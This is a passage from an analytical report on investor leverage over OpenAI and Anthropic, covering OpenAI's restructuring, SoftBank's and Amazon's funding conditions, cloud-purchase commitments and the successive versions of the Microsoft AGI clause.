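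Investors did not get the nonprofit to give up its power over the board. OpenAI's lawyers wrote in their May 2025 letter that the nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and could remove any of them at any time, for any reason. It would also have consent rights over major decisions, including a sale of the company or a change to its mission.

Fortune (2025) asked whether new investors could dilute the nonprofit's control. They can dilute its shareholding, but its power does not shrink each time OpenAI sells stock, because the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, already appoints the board without a majority of the shares.

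The critics' strongest objection was that the nonprofit would have less direct control over the company between board appointments. The old LLC's operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit, and the nonprofit's board controlled the company directly. Under the revised plan, the nonprofit would choose directors who would have to consider shareholders as well as the mission. Tyler Whitmer of the *Not for Private Gain* group told Obsolete that this was "a far cry from the direct control of the LLC". In a follow-up analysis, the group concluded that five of the six safeguards it had examined were still at risk.

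This objection correctly identifies a gain for investors. Directors can cite the mission to delay a profitable model, but they now have more legal support than before for citing the shareholders' interests to release it. The change could affect how OpenAI uses its systems, though only through the directors' judgement. SoftBank's published condition gave it some say over OpenAI's structure but did not require OpenAI to train, release or restrict any model differently.

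### Whether the money caused the restructuring

OpenAI itself has provided much of the evidence that investors forced the change. Its lawyers told California's attorney general that the investments it had secured "are conditioned on near-term structure changes." Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the restructuring was a condition of SoftBank's and Thrive's investments, according to JBizNews' *Altman Concludes Testimony in Musk Trial, Denies Nonprofit Promises*. The size of SoftBank's condition also supports this view, since the $20 billion that depended on restructuring was three times what OpenAI had raised in its October 2024 round.

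These statements confirm that the conditions existed, but OpenAI had an interest in stressing them. The lawyers were trying to persuade an official not to block the restructuring. Taylor was testifying in a case in which Musk accused OpenAI of betraying its charitable purpose. In both settings, OpenAI's position looked better if it had to restructure to survive against richer competitors. Neither statement shows that OpenAI would have kept its old structure if investors had offered the same money without conditions.

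There is also good evidence that OpenAI's leaders wanted to restructure anyway. According to the same letter to the attorney general, the nonprofit's board had been considering a reorganization "for the past year". This means the discussions began around May 2024, about five months before Thrive and the other investors completed their round. In an April 2025 court filing, OpenAI (2025) argued that a PBC would help it compete for talented staff as well as capital. OpenAI also couldn't offer employees conventional shares under the old structure, so managers had a reason to change it that did not depend on any particular investor.

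Windows Central relayed a report that OpenAI also wanted to restructure to protect itself from hostile takeovers and outside interference. If that report was right, OpenAI's managers had their own reason to restructure and could have welcomed a deadline from investors, because it let them tell regulators and critics that delay would cost OpenAI billions of dollars. The letter to California's attorney general used the investors' conditions in much this way.

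Even SoftBank's influence over the timing is uncertain. The October 2024 terms gave OpenAI until October 2026. SoftBank's normal deadline was about nine months earlier, and OpenAI met it. But when the two companies announced the deal, Ghaffary's source said that OpenAI was already planning to finish by the end of 2025. SoftBank may have chosen the date, or it may have written OpenAI's own target into the contract.

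The most plausible explanation combines the two accounts. OpenAI needed far more capital than investors would provide under the old structure, and its leaders had begun to consider a change before either condition existed. Investors as a group therefore strongly influenced the decision to restructure. The specific conditions probably had less influence, but they made it expensive for OpenAI to abandon or delay the restructuring, and SoftBank's also specified which part of the structure had to change.

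### Why investors accepted nonprofit control

SoftBank could pay less if OpenAI failed to restructure, but an attorney general could try to stop the restructuring altogether, a power no ordinary investor could match. The May 2025 reversal is the clearest case in this history of outsiders changing a plan OpenAI had already announced. The change went against what investors had reportedly wanted, and OpenAI had no obvious commercial reason to concede. OpenAI itself credited public officials and civic leaders.

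SoftBank's deadline may even have given the attorneys general more leverage over OpenAI. If OpenAI had fought them in court, it could have missed the deadline and lost the $20 billion, even if it eventually won the case. It therefore had a strong reason to settle quickly on terms they would accept. A condition that an investor sets to pressure a company can also give leverage to anyone else who can stop the company from meeting it.

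By then, rejecting the revised plan would probably have led to a long dispute or no restructuring. Goto acknowledged that other parties might intervene but said "that's out of our control." Insisting on the original plan would not have made the attorneys general approve it, and it would have put at risk the financial changes that SoftBank's condition covered.

The revised plan gave investors those changes. This is the simplest explanation of Goto's remark that nothing had really changed, so SoftBank may not have settled for less than its contract promised. Other investors also found the new structure acceptable, according to reporting by The Information cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025). Obsolete suggests that the directors' new duty to shareholders helped win them over, because investors are more familiar with a parent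 that appoints and dismisses directors than with a charity that runs the business itself.

The reversal is weak evidence of what happens when officials and investors seriously disagree, because the attorneys general prevailed over a preference that SoftBank had apparently not written into its funding condition. They might have met much more resistance if they had tried to keep the capped returns, since OpenAI would have failed SoftBank's condition and lost its claim to half of the $40 billion.

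Investors may also have thought that the nonprofit was unlikely to use its power against them. When its board dismissed Altman in 2023, employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and the board soon reversed its decision. The power to appoint directors is worth less if its holders can't bear the consequences of using it. A former employee told Obsolete that by 2025 the board was full of Altman's loyalists. OpenAI's lawyers maintained that the nonprofit had emerged "stronger than ever", with more independent directors and tighter rules on conflicts of interest. An investor who believed the former employee would have seen little reason to spend money or time removing a power that the nonprofit would probably never use.

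## Judging money paid on milestones or tied to cloud purchases

SoftBank's 2025 agreement would have let it pay less if OpenAI missed a deadline. Amazon's 2026 agreement with OpenAI instead named events that would require Amazon to pay. On 27 February, Amazon agreed to buy $15 billion of OpenAI's preferred stock on 31 March and another $35 billion later. The two companies also signed commercial agreements on cloud services and joint products. Amazon published the contract for the $35 billion with some passages blacked out, so readers can check many of its terms directly.

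### How the $35 billion could fall due

Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026) fixed the price of the later shares at about $688 each, the same as the first ones. Amazon could choose to buy them early, and two events could oblige it to buy.

**Three routes to Amazon's later payment**

| Route | What starts it | When Amazon pays | How much it buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early purchase | Amazon's own decision | Sixth business day after it notifies OpenAI | Any part, or all |
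| Mandatory Funding Event | A milestone that Amazon blacked out | Five business days after OpenAI's notice | All remaining shares |
| Stock market listing | OpenAI's notice that it plans to list | Four weeks after the notice, or five business days after OpenAI publicly files its prospectus, whichever is later | All remaining shares |

The summary in Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) describes the Mandatory Funding Event only as OpenAI "meeting specified milestones", but the listing terms are much clearer. OpenAI could give notice only after confidentially filing a draft prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and had to give it at least six weeks before it expected to list. Amazon would therefore normally pay before the shares began trading. If its purchase was delayed until after the listing, Amazon would receive common stock at the same effective price.

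Amazon could refuse to pay if OpenAI had agreed to sell itself, was bankrupt, lacked a necessary regulatory approval or had seriously broken its promises to Amazon. Amazon could also waive any of these conditions. Two more sets of conditions are blacked out, one about the companies' commercial agreements and the other about unnamed "Specified Events" that could postpone a payment. Amazon's duty to pay may therefore have been weaker than the published text suggests.

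The commitment would end on 31 December 2028 if Amazon had not bought all the shares by then. It would end sooner if either company validly terminated their separate joint collaboration agreement, which neither has published.

### Which company the triggers put under pressure

Because the price was fixed, Amazon could buy OpenAI's shares for less than they were worth if their value rose. If their value fell, Amazon would prefer to wait, but OpenAI could make it buy by reaching the milestone or listing on a stock exchange. For example, if the shares had lost 30 percent of their value by the time OpenAI reached the milestone, Amazon would have had to pay $35 billion for shares worth $24.5 billion.

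The contract made that duty hard to escape. Either company could ask a Delaware court for specific performance, an order to carry out the deal instead of paying compensation, and both gave up the right to argue that such an order would be inappropriate. Amazon's parent company guaranteed the payment in case the subsidiary that signed the contract ran out of money. Once a trigger had occurred and the conditions were met, Amazon could not have demanded a concession from OpenAI in return for paying.

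OpenAI would also lose its claim to the $35 billion if it neither listed nor reached the milestone by the end of 2028. That sum was 29 percent of the $122 billion round, which gave OpenAI a real reason to list. But it had almost three years to do one or the other, and Amazon would lose its right to buy at the old price on the same day.

Amazon would have gained the most leverage if OpenAI had done badly. If OpenAI's value had been falling and it had no prospect of reaching the milestone or listing its shares, it would have needed money that Amazon no longer had to provide. Amazon could then have asked for better terms, much as the October 2024 investors could have done by using their right to repayment.

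The link to the collaboration agreement could have given Amazon leverage sooner. If OpenAI broke that agreement badly enough for Amazon to end it, Amazon would also have been released from its $35 billion commitment. According to GeekWire, nobody outside the companies knows what would justify ending the agreement.

According to Amazon's press release, OpenAI would develop customised models for Amazon's products and build software with Amazon that lets AI agents keep track of earlier work. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, would be the only outside cloud provider to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for companies that run AI agents. These terms give Amazon a limited commercial say over how OpenAI's technology is used, but no published term lets it decide whether a model is safe to release.

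### The reported AGI milestone

While the companies were still negotiating, shortly before they signed, The Information reported that the $35 billion could depend on OpenAI going public or reaching AGI, citing three people who had communicated with OpenAI executives. The signed contract confirms the part about going public. The part about AGI could be correct, but the relevant definition is blacked out.

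Altman told CNBC on the day of the announcement, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire took this as a sign that Amazon's deal had no AGI clause like the one in Microsoft's contract. But Altman ruled out only deals that end when OpenAI reaches AGI. A clause that made Amazon pay at that point would not end the deal, so his statement is compatible with The Information's report.

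A better reason to doubt that AGI was the only milestone is that Amazon, in its own announcement, promised the $35 billion "in the coming months when certain conditions are met." Amazon is unlikely to have expected AGI within months, and Altman had said only that OpenAI was open to going public "at the right time". The milestones may have included a more ordinary one, such as a sales target or the delivery of a joint product. Amazon may also have already intended to use its option to buy early.

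AGI would also be a poor trigger for such a large payment, because there is no agreed test for it. OpenAI could gain $35 billion by declaring that it had reached AGI, and Amazon would have five business days to pay or dispute the claim.

### Why Amazon paid before a listing

Amazon completed the investment in summer 2026. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, citing Amazon's 31 July filing, reports that the company invested $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the remaining $21.3 billion after 30 June. The filing gave no reason.

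A listing cannot have forced either payment, because OpenAI had filed its draft prospectus only confidentially and Amazon could not be required to pay until after a public filing.

Drecksler (2026), in *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment*, writes that the filing doesn't identify which milestones released the money, which assumes that milestones did release it. Amazon bought 39 percent of the remaining shares first, which fits a voluntary purchase better, because a milestone would normally have obliged it to buy them all at once.

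Two other explanations are consistent with the contract. A regulatory delay could have split a compulsory purchase in two, because if the law let Amazon buy only some of the shares, Amazon had to buy those first and the rest later. Amazon might also have chosen to buy the first part and then been required to buy the rest when OpenAI reached a milestone in July.

Amazon had a financial reason to buy the shares, which cost it $35 billion and were worth about $51 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI obtained that autumn. But that doesn't fully explain the timing. An investor with a fixed-price option usually does better by waiting, because it keeps its cash and can decline to buy if the price falls. Amazon may therefore have had to pay the second part, or it may have wanted to support a large cloud customer that needed cash.

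Whatever the reason, the payment ended any leverage the $35 billion had given Amazon, so OpenAI did not risk losing any of Amazon's money when it postponed its listing until 2027. If the $35 billion had still been unpaid in the autumn, when OpenAI was struggling to raise $20 billion from other investors, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to list sooner.

### Fixed dates for SoftBank, computing targets for Anthropic

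SoftBank's $30 billion investment in the same round depended much less on what OpenAI achieved than Amazon's did. All three of SoftBank's instalments had set dates, so it could not delay one if OpenAI missed a technical or commercial target. Only 30 percent of Amazon's investment had a fixed date.

Nvidia also committed $30 billion. GeekWire gives the total but not a payment schedule. The Straits Times described $35 billion as dependent on a listing or AGI. That is exactly the size of Amazon's later commitment, which suggests that Nvidia's money carried no such condition.

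Amazon and Google both attached targets to the money they promised Anthropic in 2026. According to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*, Amazon agreed to provide up to $15 billion in $5 billion tranches, each tied to a computing-capacity milestone. Google had committed another $20 billion tied to performance targets, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026).

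Reports disagree about how much Amazon had already invested in Anthropic. Mint reports that it had invested $13 billion and could invest $20 billion more, while Hindustan Times gives $18 billion and $15 billion. Both pairs add up to $33 billion, so the reports probably differ over whether to count one $5 billion payment as already made. The $18 billion figure seems more current, because Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* (2026) reports that Amazon invested $10 billion in the second quarter alone, which would leave $8 billion from earlier years.

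Google's figures have a similar gap. Hindustan Times reports about $23 billion invested and $20 billion to come, whereas Infobae reported $12 billion and $30 billion. The totals differ by about $1 billion.

If Amazon's milestones require Anthropic to use more of Amazon's computing capacity to receive each tranche, the investment works partly as a discount for a large customer. Amazon might also be able to delay payment by opening data centres late, unless the contract protects Anthropic against this. A target that counted capacity from any supplier would be harder for Amazon to influence.

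Even so, these tranches give Amazon little leverage. One $5 billion payment is less than 4 percent of the reserves Anthropic held in June 2026, before its listing brought in more. Anthropic also has time to meet the milestones. The commitment expires 30 months after a "liquidity event", according to Amazon's quarterly report, quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). If the November 2026 listing counts as one, Anthropic has until May 2029.

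Amazon could also hurt itself by withholding money. Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla (2026) found in *Amazon postQ* that $53.4 billion of non-operating income, mostly from investments, lifted Amazon's second-quarter profit. Its Anthropic preferred stock alone rose in value by $50.5 billion, according to AllMind. If withholding a $5 billion tranche reversed a tenth of that gain, Amazon would lose about the same amount on paper.

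### How investors pair shares with cloud purchases

In a paired deal, a cloud provider buys shares in an AI company, and the AI company agrees to buy computing from the provider. Some of the invested cash then returns to the provider as revenue, while the provider keeps the shares. Critics call such deals circular. The deals do require the provider to build and run data centres, but they can make both the investment and the demand for cloud services look more independent than they are.

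OpenAI and Amazon negotiated Amazon's investment and OpenAI's larger cloud purchases together. Bloomberg's *Amazon in Talks to Invest $50 Billion in OpenAI, Expand Ties* (2026) reported that they were discussing both a month before they signed. OpenAI then added $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion agreement with AWS. As part of this, it promised to use about 2 gigawatts of computing capacity based on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip.

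Anthropic made a similar agreement with Microsoft and the chip maker Nvidia in November 2025. Microsoft would invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, and Anthropic would buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud computing, according to tportal's *Novi moćan AI savez*.

Anthropic's prospectus gives minimum purchases from each of its three big cloud providers. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* drew on a confidential draft that listed $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $31.4 billion for Microsoft. In the version Anthropic later published, Google's figure had risen to $114.5 billion and Microsoft's to $44.9 billion. The table compares the latest figures with the sums invested.

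**Cloud purchases compared with investment**

| Buyer and investor | Cloud purchases | Invested so far | Purchases per dollar invested | Purchases per dollar if the investor pays every remaining commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Amazon | $138bn | $50bn | $2.80 | $2.80 |
| Anthropic and Amazon | $110bn | $18bn | $6.10 | $3.30 |
| Anthropic and Google | $114.5bn | $23bn | $5.00 | $2.70 |
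| Anthropic and Microsoft | $44.9bn | $5bn | $9.00 | $9.00 |

These ratios do not measure profit. The provider has to spend much of the money on chips, buildings and electricity, and it receives the payments over many years. A more useful figure is the profit margin at which the purchases would repay the investment even if the shares became worthless. Ignoring interest, Amazon would need a margin of 36 percent on OpenAI's purchases and about 16 percent on Anthropic's minimum purchases.

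The ratios also don't show how much computing the AI companies would have bought anyway. OpenAI signed the original $38 billion agreement with AWS in November 2025, before Amazon owned any of its shares. RTÉ's *OpenAI, Amazon strike $38 billion deal for ChatGPT maker to use AWS* reported that the deal came a week after OpenAI's restructuring. Until October 2025, Microsoft had a right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing, so OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the business before taking it elsewhere.

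According to GeekWire, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services in exchange for changes that removed Microsoft's right of first refusal and let OpenAI develop products with other companies. This is stronger evidence of investor leverage than anything in the published Amazon contract, because OpenAI made the commitment partly to remove a right its investor held. Microsoft's leverage came from that existing contractual right and did not depend on a threat to withhold new investment.

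### Which side a purchase commitment binds

Anthropic must pay Google the minimum even if it doesn't need the computing. Its prospectus, as quoted by CNA, reads, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." Amazon's contract has a similar clause and runs until April 2036. According to Mint, Anthropic can cancel it only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract. Anthropic accepted far less risk in its deal with xAI because it can cancel most of it with 90 days' notice.

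Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments to Amazon and Google together average about $27 billion a year. It spent $8.95 billion on computing from all suppliers in the first half of 2026, a rate of about $18 billion a year, so it has to keep growing to use what it has promised to buy. This may be easy, since demand for its models has regularly exceeded the computing it had available. But if demand fell, Anthropic could not cut its spending below these minimums.

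A long contract also binds the provider. Amazon and Google have to supply the computing if they want the guaranteed revenue, and a serious failure could free Anthropic from its obligation. A guaranteed supply may be worth the risk of paying for unused capacity if a company expects computing to remain scarce.

Still, a cloud provider could do much more damage by withholding computing than by withholding a tranche of investment. Anthropic could cover a missing $5 billion from its reserves, but it could not quickly replace a data centre. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that moving to other providers would be "costly, time-consuming", Hindustan Times reports. A provider that refused outright to supply computing would probably break its contract. It could apply pressure less openly by giving its own AI teams the newest chips first, which Anthropic might find harder to prove or prevent.

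The same providers also sell Anthropic's models to their own cloud customers. These sales produced 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The platforms kept about 16 cents of each dollar sold through them in 2025, according to a calculation in Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Anthropic therefore relies on Amazon and Google for customers as well as computing, and would still do so if they sold all their shares.

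A large fixed bill can make caution more expensive for Anthropic, although none of the disclosed purchase terms specifies when it must train or release a model. If Anthropic paused a training run over a safety concern, it would still owe its minimum payments. It could reduce the loss by using the idle chips to serve customers, since it runs its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to its prospectus, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Withdrawing a model already in use by customers would cost more, because Anthropic would lose that model's revenue and still have to pay for the chips.

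## Following a right that changes when AGI is declared

For almost seven years, Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI said that Microsoft would lose rights once OpenAI declared that it had built artificial general intelligence (AGI). These provisions, known as the AGI clause, depended on how capable OpenAI's models became, whereas Anthropic's minimum purchases depend on dates and dollar amounts. Unlike most funding conditions, the clause let the company withhold something from its investor rather than the reverse.

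The two companies rewrote the clause several times before they dropped it.

**The AGI clause in each version**

| Version | Who declares AGI | Definition | What Microsoft loses | How long its rights otherwise last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | OpenAI's board | A highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Rights to technology from AGI onward | Not reported |
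| 2023 (as reported) | OpenAI's board, by a method Microsoft approves | "Sufficient AGI": able to generate the maximum profits early investors could claim, about $100bn | Its exclusive rights | 2030 |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, and an expert panel verifies | Not given in the announcement | Exclusivity, research rights and the revenue share | Models and products to 2032, research to 2030 |
| April 2026 | Nobody, in the published terms | None in the published terms | Nothing | Models and products to 2032, revenue share to 2030 or until it reaches a cap |

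### What the 2019 licence left out

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, putting in $1 billion. OpenAI said at the time that it needed a lot of money for computing but did not want to become a product company. Instead, it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them.

The contract became public as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* reports that it defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work." OpenAI took this almost word for word from its Charter, the 2018 statement of its mission. The definition does not specify how much work counts as "most", or whether a system qualifies if people still have to check its output. The contract left OpenAI's board to decide whether a system met the definition.

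Accounts differ on how much Microsoft would have lost if AGI had been declared. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, describes Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology as becoming null and void. GeekWire describes a narrower loss, with Microsoft cut off from future models. The phrase "pre-AGI technologies" fits GeekWire's account better. Under that account, Microsoft could have kept selling the older models, although customers might soon have preferred a competitor's newer ones.

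Accounts conflict on whether Microsoft would keep its access to OpenAI's technology after AGI. In 2024, a source told The Information that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI, according to The Decoder. Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati, in *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation*, later reported that OpenAI's board could cut off access before 2030. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported the second account at a trial in May 2026, when he testified that the early agreements gave Microsoft no interest in OpenAI's technology after AGI (Piedmont Exedra, 2026).

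### The $100 billion test

In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a financial definition of AGI the year before. In the wording Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI "only when" its systems could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to. According to documents OpenAI had given investors, that maximum was about $100 billion.

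A later report by the same outlet, summarised in The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, described the test differently. When Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023, the companies added a second concept, "Sufficient AGI", to the original clause. Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that the company's AI could generate the maximum profits, even if OpenAI hadn't yet earned them. However, Microsoft had to approve the board's method for determining this.

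Evidence from the trial supports the amount. The Decoder reports that Microsoft's share of the maximum was $92 billion. In a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, the company's president, Brad Smith, projected a return of $92 billion on a cumulative investment of $13 billion, according to GeekWire. The memo does not establish that the companies tied AGI to that sum, so that claim still rests on The Information's reporting.

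It is therefore misleading to say that OpenAI and Microsoft simply defined AGI as $100 billion in profit. The test concerned what the AI could earn, and if the later report is right, it existed alongside the 2019 definition rather than replacing it. The earlier report's wording, "only when", suggests otherwise. If the contract said that, OpenAI's board could not have declared AGI on technical grounds alone.

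Under either version, the financial test made AGI harder to declare. OpenAI did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so any forecast of $100 billion would have been easy to dispute, and Microsoft could object to the method. A footnote in Smith's memo also showed Microsoft's maximum return rising by 20 percent a year from 2025. After four increases, the maximum would grow from $92 billion to $191 billion. If the test followed the maximum, OpenAI would have had to show that its AI could earn about twice as much as when the companies agreed on the test.

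### A veto against a declaration

By 2025, OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure. Microsoft wanted to eliminate OpenAI's rights under the AGI clause and keep its own rights to OpenAI's technology beyond 2030.

Microsoft had been able to block major decisions at OpenAI since its first investment. An OpenAI memo from June 2019, which GeekWire found among the court filings, gave investors approval rights over "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure, payments to the partners, a merger or a dissolution. Approval required a majority of the limited partners, the investors in the for-profit arm, weighted by contribution. Microsoft had contributed 85 percent of the total, so no Major Decision could pass without its approval.

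Michael Wetter, a Microsoft corporate development executive, testified that this right covered OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation. He also said that Microsoft had "zero voting rights" and no role on OpenAI's board. Microsoft could not choose a director, and the observer seat it later held for a time gave it no vote, but it could still stop OpenAI from changing its legal form.

The veto gave Microsoft considerable leverage because OpenAI could find other investors but could not proceed without Microsoft's consent. OpenAI also had little time, since it could lose $20 billion if it missed SoftBank's year-end deadline.

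Microsoft had less to lose from a delay than OpenAI did. According to The Decoder, it threatened to stall the negotiations, which would have blocked OpenAI's route to a stock market listing but preserved Microsoft's rights to revenue and future profits. A delay would still have hurt Microsoft, because its claim on OpenAI's profits would have remained capped and OpenAI, in which it held a large stake, would have had less money to spend on its next models. Its threat to delay was therefore more believable than a threat to block the restructuring for good.

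OpenAI could use the AGI clause in reply. Altman suggested in the negotiations that AGI was close. Nadella dismissed such talk as hype and proposed a much harder test, 10 percent annual growth in the world economy. Declaring AGI would almost certainly have led to a lawsuit, and OpenAI would have struggled to attract other investors during the case. But Microsoft had built products such as its Copilot assistants on OpenAI's models, so even a small chance of losing access could justify a large concession.

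OpenAI and Microsoft also disputed several other terms. OpenAI wanted to pay Microsoft less than 20 percent of its revenue. Microsoft could not develop its own AGI before 2030, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Decoder. One proposed compromise would have replaced AGI in the clause with "artificial superintelligence", a more distant threshold. OpenAI would have kept a version of the clause, but it would have been less likely to take effect.

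They also had to agree on how many shares Microsoft would get for its old claim. Morgan Stanley, advising Microsoft, valued OpenAI at between $122 billion and $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, advising OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. Investors normally argue for a higher valuation, but Microsoft's adviser probably chose the lower one because Microsoft was exchanging a capped claim for a percentage of the company. If such a claim were worth $50 billion, it would equal a third of a $150 billion company but only 14 percent of a $353 billion one.

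On 11 September 2025 the companies signed a memorandum of understanding, which Microsoft described as non-binding, and gave themselves 45 days to reach a final agreement. They announced it on 28 October.

### The October 2025 agreement

OpenAI and Microsoft kept AGI as a contractual event but changed its consequences. According to the companies' summary, OpenAI would still declare AGI, and an independent expert panel would then have to verify the declaration. GeekWire instead describes the panel as making the declaration. Under the process in the summary, the panel could block a premature declaration but could not require OpenAI to declare AGI if it delayed. The summary leaves out who would choose the experts, what evidence they would see and how long they could take.

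Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would now run through 2032 and include models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The main purpose of the original clause was to cut Microsoft off from new models, but a verified declaration of AGI would no longer do that. It would still end the revenue share and make Microsoft's rights non-exclusive.

A declaration of AGI would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its systems. Those rights would expire in 2030 even without a declaration. Research here includes models intended only for internal use or research, but excludes model weights (the trained numbers that make a model work), model architecture and the code for running and adjusting models. In practice, Microsoft could keep using the models OpenAI sold after AGI, while OpenAI could withhold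 its newest methods and any system it used only in-house.

Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, its models would have to stay within limits on training compute. The companies described these limits as "significantly larger" than the systems then used to train leading models. The limits therefore did not restrict Microsoft when it signed, but they could have done so after a few years of growth in training compute.

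The remaining terms were commercial. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. OpenAI could develop some products with third parties and offer its models to US national security agencies through any cloud provider. Developers who used those models through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another, would still have to use Azure. Microsoft lost any claim to OpenAI's consumer hardware.

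Microsoft gained more security than it gave up. It had feared that OpenAI's board would end its access, but after October 2025 no board decision could take away its rights to models and products. It also received a stake worth about $135 billion, with no cap on its return. The right of first refusal it gave up had already lost some value, since OpenAI was getting server capacity from Oracle and Google before the agreement.

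OpenAI's most urgent gain was Microsoft's consent, without which it would have missed SoftBank's deadline. The $250 billion was a smaller concession than it appears, because OpenAI would receive computing it needed in return. OpenAI also kept the prospect of ending the revenue share, a prospect that became more valuable as its sales grew. Microsoft's veto clearly affected these terms, but OpenAI also gained much more freedom to work with Microsoft's competitors.

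### Why the companies reopened the deal

The October terms lasted six months. On 27 February 2026, the day Amazon announced its $50 billion investment, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft issued a joint statement to reassure people that nothing between them had changed. They wrote that the contract still defined AGI the same way and used the same procedure to decide whether OpenAI had reached it. They added that Microsoft's licence was still exclusive and that Azure would still host every "stateless" API call to OpenAI's models, meaning a request handled without memory of earlier ones.

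The statement did not settle how OpenAI could work with Amazon. Microsoft considered suing over a possible breach of contract, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026), a Financial Times report in The Irish Times. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's plan to sell on Amazon's cloud directly prompted new talks, which Altman and Nadella led themselves.

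OpenAI (2026) announced the result on 27 April. Microsoft kept its licence to models and products through 2032 but lost exclusivity, and OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft no longer had to pay OpenAI a share, also 20 percent, of its own sales of OpenAI's models.

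The Irish Times describes a licence that continues after 2032 and a cap that is probably annual. In the announcement, however, the licence runs "through 2032" and the cap applies to the total. The Information's later figure of $38 billion is also for the total.

That figure lets us estimate what Microsoft gave up. At 20 percent, payments reach $38 billion once OpenAI has earned $190 billion in revenue. If OpenAI earned $10 billion every quarter, as it did in the third quarter of 2026, it would reach that total in 19 quarters. That is exactly the time from April 2026 to the end of 2030, so the cap would make no difference. If sales averaged $20 billion a quarter, Microsoft would collect $38 billion instead of $76 billion, and the payments would stop in the second half of 2028. This assumes that all of OpenAI's revenue counts and that the cap covers only payments due after the amendment.

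Microsoft thus exchanged an unlimited revenue share that AGI could end for a limited one that would continue regardless of AGI. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the Financial Times, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty." The amendment appealed to OpenAI because the company was growing quickly and large customers often want to buy through a cloud provider they already use.

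By then OpenAI was an important source of revenue for Microsoft. In recorded testimony that jurors heard in May 2026, Wetter put Microsoft's total revenue through the relationship at roughly $9.5 billion (Quartz, 2026). Microsoft then reported $24.1 billion for the year to June 2026 alone, so Wetter was probably describing an earlier period or counting more narrowly. Prior adds that OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of that June, about three months' worth of the year's revenue. Microsoft therefore had a creditor's interests as well as a shareholder's and a supplier's.

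### Whether a panel or a definition survives

The April announcement does not mention an expert panel or a definition of AGI. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) states that the panel no longer exists and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce AGI. The Irish Times and Field's *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead* both report that the companies scrapped the clause.

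Some of this reporting is inferred from one phrase, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison takes it to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, "as far as I can tell", and *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* calls it an apparent reference to the clause. The source close to Microsoft gave firmer evidence, saying that Microsoft no longer had to fear OpenAI "triggering the AGI clause".

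After October 2025, an AGI declaration could still affect Microsoft's exclusivity, the revenue share and Microsoft's research rights. The April amendment ended the exclusivity and separated the revenue share from technical progress, so a declaration could no longer affect either one. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had set up a "wind-down process" to stop transferring frontier research except where Microsoft needs it to sell products. Once that process is complete, the research rights will not depend on AGI either.

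It is less clear whether the compute thresholds still apply, because the April announcement does not mention them. They covered models that Microsoft built with OpenAI's technology before a declaration of AGI. If they remain in force, the contract may still need a definition of AGI and someone to apply it. They probably matter little, and less over time, because Microsoft will receive less of OpenAI's research and, HotHardware reported, was developing frontier models in-house by June 2026.

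OpenAI's Charter still defines AGI, but it does so as part of the company's mission. Declaring AGI under the Charter would not transfer money or rights between OpenAI and Microsoft.

### Mission protection or bargaining chip

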